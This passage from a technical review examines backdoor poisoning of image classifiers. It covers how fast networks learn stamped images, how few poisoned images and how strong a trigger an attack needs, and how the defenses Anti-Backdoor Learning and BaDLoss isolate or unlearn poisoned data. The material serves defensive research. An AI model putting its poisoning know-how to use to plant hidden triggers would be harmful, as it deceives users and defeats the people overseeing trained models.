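score = w_object · object feature + w_trigger · trigger feature

loss = ln(1 + e^(−label · score))

Both weights start at zero, so every image has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. At that point, each image pulls a weight by half the product of its label and the feature. With 10% of the images poisoned, the average pulls are:

- object weight: 0.9 × ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.09
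- trigger weight: 0.1 × ½ × 1 = 0.05

With 1% poisoned, they are 0.099 and 0.005. The table follows ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 1.

| Steps | Clean loss, 10% poisoned | Poisoned loss, 10% poisoned | Clean loss, 1% poisoned | Poisoned loss, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.684 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.673 | 0.51 | 0.673 | 0.686 |
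| 100 | 0.673 | 0.11 | 0.673 | 0.51 |

The clean loss can't fall below 0.673 because the object feature is wrong 40% of the time, so the classifier does best by giving its prediction a probability of 0.6. The poisoned loss can approach zero at either poisoning rate, since a larger trigger weight always improves the fit.

At 10% poisoning, the object weight grows faster at first, but the poisoned loss still falls faster than the clean loss. This is because a small change in the trigger weight lowers the loss on every stamped image, while a change in the object weight lowers it on 60% of clean images and raises it on the other 40%. At 1% poisoning, the trigger weight grows so slowly that the average poisoned loss stays above the clean loss until step 17.

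Poisoned images have a lower average loss, but not all of them stand out. After ten steps at 10%, stamped images with an object feature of +1 have a loss of 0.37, the lowest of all. Those with −1 have a loss of 0.64, above the 0.54 of clean images whose object feature is right. A defender who picked out the lowest losses would find half of the poisoned images and then start collecting clean ones. At 1%, even the easier half has a loss only about 0.02 below that of those clean images.

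The poisoned loss initially falls faster than the clean loss only if more than about 3.8% of the images are poisoned. That threshold depends on how hard the real task is. If the object feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, the clean loss would initially fall almost six times as fast as the poisoned loss, even at 10% poisoning.

Regularization affects what the classifier learns as well as how fast it learns. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights added to the example, the object weight settles at 0.20 and the trigger weight at 0.22 at 10% poisoning, so the stamp just outweighs an object feature of −1. At 1% poisoning, the object weight settles at 0.22 and the trigger weight at 0.02, and the stamp changes no prediction. Clean accuracy is 60% in both cases, the best possible, so a regularized classifier can learn the real task without the backdoor.

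A deep network has many object features, some far more reliable than the one in this example, and has to learn its own trigger detector. The example shows only that a stamp can be easy to fit and still be learned slowly at first when it is rare.

### A stronger trigger can make up for fewer images

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger a trigger must be when the attacker poisons fewer images. It defines strength, α, as the distance by which the trigger shifts an image. In a linear classifier, the weight that detects the trigger grows in proportion to πα, where π is the poisoned share of the class under attack. Stamping a test image shifts it by α again, so the trigger changes the image's score in proportion to πα². To get the same change in score with a hundredth of the poisoned images, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as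 strong.

The next model adds one quadratic feature, which responds to the square of the shift. The feature's weight grows with πα² and its response to a stamped image grows with α², so its effect on the score is proportional to πα⁴. With a hundredth as many poisoned images, the trigger now needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong to have the same effect. On data modeled on the MNIST digits 3 and 8, with π at 1% and α at 1, the ASR was 97% with the quadratic feature and 15% without it.

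The result supports the view that networks are vulnerable because they can form new features, but the calculation assumes much of this ability. Seddik and Seddik align the quadratic feature with the trigger in advance. When they instead learn the direction through training, its overlap with the trigger is 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also assume two classes with normally distributed data, and their trigger shifts the image along the direction in which the data vary most, whereas a patch changes a few fixed pixels.

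*Mithridates* directly measures the minimum amount of poisoned data. It is meant to help engineers assess how vulnerable a training setup is to unknown attacks, so it uses a task that should be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. The test overwrites 5% of each poisoned input with a fixed random pattern and gives all these inputs the same label. On CIFAR-10, the pattern covers about 154 of the 3,072 color values, compared with 27 for a 3 by 3 patch.

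The engineer trains the model repeatedly with poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1% and plots the attack success rate (ASR) against the poisoning rate. The "resistance point" is roughly the poisoning rate at which the ASR reaches half its maximum. It was 0.006%, or three images, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.004%, or about 51 of 1.28 million images, on the full ImageNet dataset.

Real attacks on CIFAR-10 had higher resistance points: nine images for an optimized pattern added only to images already in the target class, 97 for a single pixel, and 128 for a pattern that changed position and size. These results fit the assumption that the large fixed pattern is easier to learn, but a few attacks can't establish that for every backdoor. An attacker could also use an even larger pattern, but *Mithridates* excludes such attacks as pointless because a patch covering 2% to 10% of an image can fool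 an unpoisoned model.

It is hard to stop a network from learning a trigger from so few images without harming the real task, because some useful patterns are rare too. *Mithridates* searched for better training settings and raised the CIFAR-10 resistance point about fivefold, which lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Raising it a hundredfold reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 46.9%. In another test, with 90% of the cat images removed, settings that resisted the backdoor also lowered accuracy on cats.

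### Does a successful trigger have to be easy?

The attacker can't extend training or change the loss function, and usually controls only a small share of the images. If the network still learns the trigger well enough to recognize it on new images, the trigger must be learnable from that share in an ordinary training run. This doesn't show that the network learns the trigger before the real task, because a trigger that takes 80 of 100 epochs to learn still gives the attacker a working backdoor.

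*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes the requirement. It defines memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. Poisoning can succeed exactly when this number is above zero. A linear classifier for MNIST gets such capacity from any corner pixel that is dark in every clean image, because that pixel's weight has no effect on clean digits.

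Manoj and Blum assume two classes, a type of classifier that can label all the clean data correctly, and training that minimizes error on the training set. They prove that in some settings, including this linear one, the number of stamped examples the attacker needs doesn't grow with the size of the clean dataset. But capacity is about what a classifier can represent, so a stamp could meet this condition and still take a long time to learn.

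Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make the stronger assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They argue that a defender must make some assumption of this kind, because a backdoor can look like any natural feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball".

Strength here means the effect of one more training example. For the trigger, it is how much one more stamped training image changes the lead of the label's score over the other scores, measured on a stamped image that wasn't used in training. If the lead is 2.0 after training on 100 stamped images and 2.1 after training on 101, the trigger's strength at 100 is 0.1. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that at a chosen fraction of the poisoned images, the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in the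 same number of images. They also assume that adding up a separate contribution from each training image closely predicts the network's output.

"Backdoor Learning Curves" justifies the first assumption by noting that the lead is small without stamped images and large with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the steep rise may not occur at the chosen fraction, and this reasoning doesn't compare the trigger with other features.

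Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small ResNets for each, usually on random halves of the data. They scored every training image by its estimated trigger strength and calculated how often a random poisoned image outscored a random clean one. Poisoned images scored higher at least 97% of the time in seven settings, but only 60.9% of the time in the eighth, which used relabeled images and 5% poisoning. In that setting, half the data contained about 1,250 stamped images, and adding another no longer changed the output. When they trained on 30% of the data, with about 750 stamped images, the figure rose to 99.3%.

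The exception failed the test because the trigger was too easy to learn. The networks had already learned it from fewer images, so its measured strength was close to zero. Strength at one point is therefore a poor measure of how easy a trigger is to learn. It also reflects the effect of more data rather than the speed of training.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a theorem that comes closer to the claim that poisoning requires a learnable trigger. Could an attacker install a trigger rule that works reliably but that nobody else can reconstruct, as with a digital signature? Kaneko's proof that poisoning can't do this takes three steps:

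1. The attacker trains a model on examples labeled by whether they satisfy the trigger rule.
2. The finished model activates the backdoor on new inputs that satisfy the rule and rarely on others, so it is itself a classifier for the rule.
3. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate classifier.

Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. In tests on four language models, Kaneko used sequences of 16 numbers and 10,000 poisoned trigger examples. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models identified new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did about as well. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models stayed near 50% accuracy, although the attacker's models fit more than 80% of their training examples.

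The theorem assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels, that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and that the defender can inspect the whole model. It doesn't cover attackers who write weights by hand or optimize the poisoned inputs against a secret key. "Efficient" means that training time grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. This definition doesn't set a maximum number of epochs or involve a comparison with the real task.

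The defender must also have examples already labeled as triggered or not. For a corner patch, training images sorted into stamped and unstamped would make reconstruction trivial, but sorting them is the problem loss-based isolation is meant to solve.

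## Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021): separating poisoned images by how fast their loss falls

Li and colleagues designed Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) for a defender who trains on data that may be poisoned and has no images known to be clean. After 20 epochs, ABL picks out the images with the lowest loss (500 for CIFAR-10). It later trains the network to stop predicting those images' given labels.

### Nine attacks and their loss curves

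Li and colleagues first measured how quickly a network learns poisoned images. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in turn and trained a WideResNet-16-1 on each mixture, without cropping or flipping the images. Six of the attacks add a pattern to the pixels:

- BadNets: a checkerboard patch
- Trojan: a watermark
- Blend: random noise mixed into the whole image
- Dynamic: a pattern that varies from image to image
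- SIG: faint stripes across the whole image
- CL: a patch combined with noise, added only to images that already belong to the target class

The other three (feature collision, DFST and LBA) target the network's internal features.

The average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine runs. After two epochs, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero for every attack except SIG, feature collision and LBA.

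Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger an attack is, the faster the loss on its poisoned images falls. However, a high final attack success rate (ASR) doesn't guarantee a steep early drop. The three slower attacks had the lowest ASRs of the nine, but two of them, SIG and LBA, still reached 99.46% and 99.13%, compared with at least 99.76% for the six fast ones. The loss on BadNets images also fell more slowly when 1% of the images were poisoned than when 10% were, yet the ASR at 1% still reached 99.52%.

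A different experiment supports the finding that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a WideResNet-16-1 a second branch, only two layers deep, that ran straight from the image to the classifier. They averaged the outputs of the two branches and trained both together. In the early epochs of five attacks, the small branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the deep one, as expected if learning a trigger takes a smaller network than learning the real task.

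This early lead did not by itself keep the backdoor out of the main network, which still had an ASR of 99.91% against BadNets when trained without extra loss terms to separate the branches. When Zhu and colleagues added those terms and discarded the small branch after training, the remaining network had an ASR of 0% and a clean accuracy of 89.83%.

### Why removing low-loss images fails

Li and colleagues found it ineffective to train for a few epochs, discard the images with the lowest loss and retrain from scratch. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but some have a high loss and stay in the training set. Removing 99% of 5,000 stamped images would still leave 50, and attacks such as Trojan and Dynamic can succeed with 50 or 100. Training longer before discarding images doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images also have a low loss.

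The second problem shows up in the precision of the selection, which is the share of selected images that are poisoned. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, only 130 of the 500 lowest-loss images (26%) were poisoned, while a random selection would contain about 50. Precision was 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB. The gap between the loss curves opens in the first few epochs, so a selection made before epoch 20 might have been more precise.

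Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, saw a similar decline using entropy, which is low when a network gives nearly all its probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability evenly. Under the Blend attack, poisoned images had lower entropy than clean ones, but the difference shrank toward the end of training. Using entropy at a single epoch to select clean images occasionally excluded nearly all the poisoned ones, but more often let many of them in.

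### Holding the loss near 0.5

The first stage of ABL tries to preserve the gap by keeping clean images from reaching a low loss. Li and colleagues call the technique local gradient ascent. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the network minimizes

average over all images of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is an image's loss and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. The sign is +1 when the loss is above the threshold and −1 when it is below. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of 61%.

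An image with a loss of 2.0 contributes +2.0 to the average, and training lowers its loss in the usual way. An image with a loss of 0.2 contributes −0.2. Training lowers this contribution too, for example to −0.3, which raises the image's loss toward 0.5. The network can learn to classify an ordinary image correctly but can't stay very confident about it.

The same rule applies to stamped images, but Li and colleagues argue that the loss on these images drops fast enough to get past the threshold instead of settling at 0.5. The gradient of cross-entropy may explain how this happens. For each image, the gradient with respect to the label's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of that label.

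| Loss | Probability of the label | Direction of training | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.14 | Loss falls | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | Loss rises | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | Loss rises | 0.01 |

The push back toward the threshold is 18 times weaker for an image whose loss has dropped to 0.01 than for one at 0.2. Stamped images share a trigger, so one update can lower the loss on all of them together. A few such updates could take their losses far enough below the threshold that the push back is very weak. Clean images have less in common, so their losses would tend to approach the threshold more slowly.

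Precision rose to 100% on all three datasets with the threshold at 0.5, and was also 100% at 1.0 and 1.5. Higher thresholds widened the gap between the two losses but made training less stable.

The exact formula seems to matter little. Flooding, an older technique against overfitting, minimizes |ℓ − b| + b, where b is a chosen loss level. If b equals γ and the rule applies to each image separately, flooding has the same gradient as local gradient ascent. When Li and colleagues used flooding instead, the defense performed about as well against four attacks, with slightly higher ASRs for Blend and Dynamic.

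### Unlearning from a tenth of the stamped images

After epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the CIFAR-10 example with 5,000 stamped images, that is 500 images. If all 500 are stamped (100% precision), the other 4,500 stamped images stay in the supposedly clean set of 49,500, which is still 9.1% poisoned.

The defender therefore can't simply train on the remaining images. ABL uses the isolated ones as examples of what the network should forget, in a step called global gradient ascent. The network now minimizes

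average loss on the remaining images − average loss on the isolated images

This lowers the loss on the 49,500 images and raises it on the 500, this time with no threshold at which the rise stops.

The 500 isolated images can outweigh the 4,500 stamped images left in the training set because the formula subtracts one average from another, which gives each isolated image 99 times the weight of a remaining one. The 4,500 stamped images make up only about 9% of the first average, while the 500 make up all of the second. If the loss has the same gradient for every stamped image, the 500 weaken the model's response to the stamp 11 times as strongly as the 4,500 reinforce it.

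The poisoned images should respond alike because they share one trigger and one target class. A change in the weights that stops the patch from raising the airplane score on 500 of them should also stop it on the other 4,500 and on new images. An attacker can weaken this shared link between patch and class by using several target classes, and *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that the rapid early drop in loss then disappears too.

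In practice, Li and colleagues added a third stage between these two. After isolation, they trained the network normally on all the images for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy, then unlearned the isolated images for 20 epochs. The middle stage gives the network more time to learn the stamp, so the final stage has to remove a well-established backdoor. Unlearning uses a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

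Li and colleagues compared gradient ascent with other ways to use the isolated images. Because most of these alternatives fail if many poisoned images remain, the researchers also tested them with 20% of the data isolated. The table shows the ASR of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 after each treatment.

| Treatment | ASR with 20% isolated (%) | ASR with 1% isolated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the isolated images' labels | 30.23 | 99.98 |
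| Relabel them using a network trained on the rest | 21.26 | 100 |
| Discard them and fine-tune all layers on the rest | 99.12 | 100 |
| Discard them and retrain from scratch | 11.21 | 100 |

ABL reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 3.04% after isolating only 1% of the training images. Retraining on the remaining images still left an ASR of 11.21% after the defender discarded 10,000 images, twice the number that were stamped. A few stamped images may have remained among the other 40,000. Discarding requires the defender to find nearly every poisoned image, whereas unlearning can work from a small sample if few of its images are clean.

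### Results for a BadNets patch

The next table gives the main results for a BadNets patch at 10% poisoning.

| Dataset | ASR without defense (%) | ASR with ABL (%) | Clean accuracy without defense (%) | Clean accuracy with ABL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 3.04 | 85.43 | 86.11 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 0.03 | 97.38 | 96.01 |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 0.94 | 84.41 | 87.76 |

ABL almost eliminated the backdoor on all three datasets. Clean accuracy also rose on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, but probably because of image augmentation rather than the defense itself. Li and colleagues used crops, flips and other augmentation in ABL's middle stage, which usually helps a network classify new images. They trained the undefended networks without augmentation because it can weaken a backdoor.

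On CIFAR-10, neural attention distillation reduced the ASR almost as far, to 3.56%, but with lower clean accuracy (82.18%). ABL's main advantage against this patch was that it did not need the trusted clean images that distillation requires, in this case 5% of the data.

The timing of isolation made little difference. Isolating images after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs gave ASRs between 1.12% and 4.05%. Isolating more images lowered the ASR further but reduced clean accuracy, because the selection then contained more clean images, which the network should not unlearn.

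ABL also worked when half of the CIFAR-10 training images carried the patch. It reduced the ASR from 100% to 4.98%, even though, by the weighting above, the unlearning effect is only about twice as strong as the training effect of the 24,500 stamped images that remain. Clean accuracy fell from 75.31% to 70.52%. With 70% of the images stamped, the ASR after ABL was 5.02%. ABL was much less effective against Blend and Dynamic, leaving ASRs of 27.28% and 25.74% at 50% poisoning, and 62.28% and 69.36% at 70%.

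When the attacker stamped only 1% of the images and the defender isolated the same number, ABL reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.52% to 3.01%.

The unlearning step can also help a defender who receives a finished model. Li and colleagues combined it with Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger from the network's behavior. Using 500 clean images and the reconstructed patterns, they reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.12%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. This version depends on reconstructing the trigger well instead of on the network learning poisoned images quickly.

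### Fast-learned triggers that were hard to remove

On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, the six attacks whose loss was almost zero after two epochs were not the ones ABL defended against best. This suggests that fast learning isn't what makes an attack easy to defeat.

| Attack | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs | ASR after ABL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CL | Yes | 0 |
| BadNets | Yes | 3.04 |
| Trojan | Yes | 3.81 |
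| DFST | Yes | 5.33 |
| Blend | Yes | 16.23 |
| Dynamic | Yes | 18.46 |
| LBA | No | 0.06 |
| Feature collision | No | 0.08 |
| SIG | No | 0.09 |

All three of the slower attacks ended with an ASR below 0.1%. One likely reason is that ABL needs only 500 poisoned images with a very low loss. Even if the average loss over all 5,000 poisoned images falls slowly, the easiest tenth can still have a loss low enough for ABL to identify them.

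Blend and Dynamic show that ABL can fail to unlearn a trigger well even when the model learns it quickly. Blend was also hard to unlearn on other datasets, where its ASR after ABL was 24.59% on GTSRB and 21.42% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspect that a trigger mixed into the background is harder to isolate and unlearn because it resembles patterns that occur naturally in clean images. That can't be the whole explanation, because SIG also covers the background and ABL almost removed it on CIFAR-10. Dynamic has no fixed pattern, so unlearning it on a small sample may carry over less well to other images, although ABL reduced its ASR to 6.24% on GTSRB.

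Zhao and Wressnegger later tested ABL on a ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, using five random seeds for each attack. ABL worked reliably against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, where the ASR averaged 0.36% with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. Against Blend, the ASR averaged 34.98% with a standard deviation of 38.17 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed. Against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, the ASR averaged 59.99% with an even larger spread. A single successful run against Blend or WaNet is therefore weak evidence that the defense works.

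In the same tests, ABL reduced the BadNets ASR to 0% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, but clean accuracy fell from 61.77% to 47.14%.

### What happens when nobody has poisoned the data

ABL isolates 1% of the images whether or not any are poisoned. On a clean dataset, it isolates ordinary images that the network learns quickly, and gradient ascent then trains the network to misclassify them.

Most datasets presumably aren't poisoned, so it matters how much accuracy the defense loses on clean data. Li and colleagues found that it lost little. Clean accuracy fell from 89.12% to 88.41% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and from 97.87% to 96.41% on GTSRB. Later tests on CIFAR-10 found much larger drops. Zhao and Wressnegger report one from 94.64% to 83.42%, and Zhu and colleagues, who used the same type of network as the original paper, report one from 91.19% to 70.35%. Differences in training settings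 may explain some of the disagreement.

The poisoned images were also easier to isolate in the original experiments because Li and colleagues used no data augmentation before the isolation step. This meant that random crops did not cut the patch off any stamped training image.

Second, most of the tests used a 10% poisoning rate, so the defender had to find only 500 of 5,000 stamped images. If an attacker stamps only 250 images, which is enough for four of the six pixel attacks, at least half of the 500 isolated images must be clean. Isolation can also fail at higher poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues tested CL, the attack that combines a patch with noise, at 5% poisoning and found that all 500 isolated images were clean.

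### Broader ways to split the data

Later defenses keep the idea that the network learns poisoned images early, but don't rely on a small, pure sample. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, attach a second classifier to the early layers of the network. After a few epochs of training this classifier on all the images, they score each image by how steeply its loss has fallen:

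score = sum over epochs i ≥ 2 of (loss in epoch i − loss in epoch i − 1) / (i − 1)²

The divisor gives the earliest drop the most weight. Suppose a stamped image has losses of 2.3, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first three epochs. Its score is −2.0 − 0.2/4, or −2.05. A clean image with losses of 2.3, 1.8 and 1.5 scores −0.5 − 0.3/4, or about −0.58.

The suspect group is the 20% of images whose loss falls fastest. With 10% poisoning, at least half of this group is clean, so unlearning all of it would hurt performance on the real task. Instead, the second classifier learns the suspect images with their given labels, while the main classifier learns the other images and corrected versions of the suspect ones. The defender removes the second classifier after training.

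Jiang and colleagues chose the early layers because they had observed several channels there that respond to nearly every triggered image. This links fast learning to a small number of trigger channels, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Trigger detectors also aren't always in early layers. In the traffic-sign networks in *BadNets*, they were in the last convolutional layer.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) drops the assumption that poisoned images have a low loss and looks for any unusual loss curves. Zhao and Wressnegger keep the assumption but use it to choose clean images. They repeatedly train the network to make its uncertain predictions even less certain, and they add up the entropy of its predictions for each image over 40 epochs, which smooths out the erratic results of single epochs. They then train a new network on only the images with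 the highest totals.

On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, "Anti-Backdoor Learning" kept about 55% of the images, none of them stamped, and trained a new network on them from scratch. This network had an attack success rate of 1.00% and a clean accuracy of 94.38%, compared with 94.53% for an undefended network trained on all the data. Retraining from scratch can therefore remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, if the defender is willing to discard many clean images along with the poisoned ones.

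## BackdoorBench and BaDLoss (2024 and 2025): stamps that are not learned first

Isolating images by low loss works only if the network learns the stamped images before most of the clean ones. This happened in all nine attacks that Li and colleagues tested in 2021. In later experiments on CIFAR-10, the average loss on images stamped with some patches fell more slowly than the clean loss, or at about the same speed, yet the trained networks still had working backdoors.

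### Patches that disappear from the training images

For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean training images under three attacks: a BadNets patch, Blend (called Blended in the benchmark) and SIG. They trained PreAct-ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the poisoning rate, which ranges from 0.1% to 10% in the benchmark. For Blend and SIG, they also varied trigger strength.

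In most runs, the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss, and the difference grew with the poisoning rate and the trigger strength. But in some BadNets runs, the poisoned loss fell more slowly, although the attack success rate (ASR) was high by the end of training. Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch is too small to survive image augmentation.

A common augmentation for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to each side of the image, then cuts out a random 32 by 32 square. The square has 81 possible positions. If a 3 by 3 patch sits flush in the corner of the original image, 25 of these positions keep the whole patch, 24 keep part of it, and 32 (40%) lose it completely.

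A stamped frog image that has lost its patch is an ordinary frog image labeled "airplane". If 10% of the training images are stamped, drawn equally from the nine other classes, about 4.7% of the frog images without a visible patch have that label. Unless the network memorizes individual images, it can do no better than assign "airplane" a probability of 4.7% on all of them, for a loss of 3.1 on the mislabeled ones. Even if the loss is zero whenever any of the patch is visible, the average loss on stamped images is still about 1.2. At 1% poisoning, the same calculation gives about 2.1. A network that classifies most clean images correctly has a clean loss well below either value.

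The loss on cropped images can therefore stay high even after the network has learned the stamp. Test images aren't cropped, so the ASR can still be close to 100%.

### Gradients that agree with each other

To explain why networks usually learn poisoned images quickly, Wu and colleagues made three more measurements during training, all under the Blend attack.

The first is how often the network forgets an image, meaning it predicts the image's given label in one epoch but not the next. The network forgot poisoned images less often as the poisoning rate and trigger strength increased. It forgot them less often than clean images only when both were high enough.

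The second measurement is the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For each weight, it compares the gradients that different images produce:

ratio = (mean gradient)² / variance of the gradients

Suppose one weight's gradients on four poisoned images are 3, 4, 4 and 5. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 0.5, so the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is 32. If the gradients on four clean images are 4, 2, −1 and −3, the mean is 0.5, the variance is 7.25 and the ratio is 0.03. The poisoned images have the higher ratio because their gradients all move the weight in the same direction, while the clean images' gradients largely cancel.

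Averaged over all the weights, the ratio was much higher for poisoned images at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially in early epochs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because poisoned images all push the network toward one class while clean images push it toward ten.

The third measurement, gradient size, was also much larger for poisoned images. But a few images can't dominate training, however large and consistent their gradients are. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, CIFAR-10 contains 50 poisoned images, so only about one in ten batches of 100 images includes one.

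The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the shared label. Clean airplanes also push the network toward a single class, so they would be a better comparison group than clean images of all ten classes. The measurements also can't explain the slow BadNets runs, because Blend covers the whole image and no crop can remove it.

### Seven attacks with different loss curves

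A network may also learn a stamp slowly for reasons other than cropping. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues compared the loss curves of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50. They turned off augmentation in the runs that their defense uses to record losses.

Two of the attacks stamp the corner of the image, one with a four-pixel checkerboard and the other with a single pixel. Each stamp appears on 500 training images, or 1% of the total. Three other attacks each blend a pattern (random noise, dimples or stripes) into the whole image, another changes the image's frequencies, and Narcissus adds an optimized pattern to only 25 images.

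The loss fell faster than the clean loss for some of these attacks and more slowly for others. The order could also change during training, as it did for Narcissus images, whose loss was above the clean loss until epoch 10 and below it afterward. The network learned random noise more slowly than clean images at a low poisoning rate, but faster at a high enough one.

The loss on stamped images did not show the steep early drop seen in 2021. When Alex and colleagues put all seven attacks in one training set, the loss on single-pixel images stayed above the clean loss throughout, and the loss on checkerboard images stayed close to the clean loss. These curves are noisier than those from a single attack because training on several attacks caused sudden jumps in the loss.

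Slow learning makes sense if the stamp is rare. Until the network can detect the stamp, a stamped frog labeled "airplane" is just a mislabeled frog, and learning about real frogs raises the loss on it. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this image. If the network learns to give frogs an airplane probability of 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. The loss falls only once the network has a detector for the stamp, and 500 stamped images contribute little to building one while the network is learning the real task from 49,500 others. In the two-feature example at 1% poisoning, the poisoned loss was also above the clean loss at first.

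Other triggers in the dataset can also affect whether the network learns a stamp. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger stamped on 4% of the images had an ASR of 1.00% when it was the only attack, but 93.11% when the other attacks were present. Alex and colleagues suggest that training on the checkerboard, which was in the same corner, led the network to use that part of the image.

### Measuring how unusual a loss curve is

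Since poisoned images can have a loss that is too low or too high, BaDLoss, the defense that Alex and colleagues propose, looks for any unusual curve. The defender needs 250 images known to be clean and takes four steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including the 250 clean images, for 30% of the normal number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, this is 30 epochs.
2. Record every image's loss after each epoch. Skip any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the average of the last three recorded epochs.
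3. Compare each image's list of losses with those of the known clean images, and give the image a score based on the 50 closest.
4. Remove the 40% of images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The score is

sum over the 50 closest clean images of ln(‖s − g‖ + ε)

where s is the image's list of losses, g is the clean image's list, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The double bars again stand for the ℓ2 norm, which here gives the distance between the two lists.

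This invented example uses three epochs and only two clean images, with losses of (2.0, 1.4, 1.0) and (1.8, 1.2, 0.7).

| Image | Losses in epochs 1 to 3 | Distances to the two clean images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 1.9, 1.3, 0.8 | 0.24, 0.17 | −3.16 |
| Stamped image, learned quickly | 1.5, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.64, 1.26 | 0.72 |
| Stamped image, learned slowly | 2.6, 2.7, 2.4 | 2.00, 2.40 | 1.57 |

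BaDLoss would remove both stamped images before the ordinary one. A defender who removed the images with the lowest loss would find the first stamped image but treat the second as the least suspicious of the three.

The distance also doesn't show why a curve is unusual. A blurry photograph or an accidental labeling error can produce the same high losses as a slowly learned stamp.

### Removing 20,000 images to find 500

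The next table gives results for training sets in which the checkerboard patch was the only attack. Each cell shows the ASR, with clean accuracy in parentheses, both in percent. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | No defense | Anti-Backdoor Learning, modified | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 92.93 (92.86) | 92.36 (90.33) | 1.02 (85.49) |
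| GTSRB, 2% | 90.37 (97.02) | 1.97 (93.56) | 0.31 (94.34) |
| Imagenette, 5% | 71.75 (90.01) | 49.04 (88.89) | 29.15 (85.45) |

The middle column tests a modified version of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). Alex and colleagues found ABL's unlearning step unstable, so they removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how well low loss identifies poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, removing 7,500 low-loss images barely changed the ASR, so many of the 500 stamped images must have had a higher loss. On GTSRB, the same rule almost eliminated the backdoor, which suggests that the network learned the stamp quickly.

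BaDLoss removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points. Some loss is expected, since it discards 20,000 images and at most 500 of them can be stamped. On GTSRB, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. But with all the attacks present, BaDLoss removed 52.5% of the clean images in the rarest tenth of traffic-sign classes, compared with 25.5% in the most common tenth. A network has fewer chances to learn a rare sign, so even a clean image of one can have an unusual loss curve.

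Alex and colleagues varied the share of training images removed from CIFAR-10 to see whether a defender could remove fewer. All seven attacks were present, and about 8% of the training images were poisoned.

| Images removed (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR of the checkerboard (%) | ASR of the single pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.59 | 93.90 | 50.80 |
| 10 | 91.33 | 93.60 | 39.27 |
| 20 | 90.95 | 86.39 | 2.58 |
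| 30 | 89.88 | 41.32 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 88.43 | 1.71 | 0.92 |

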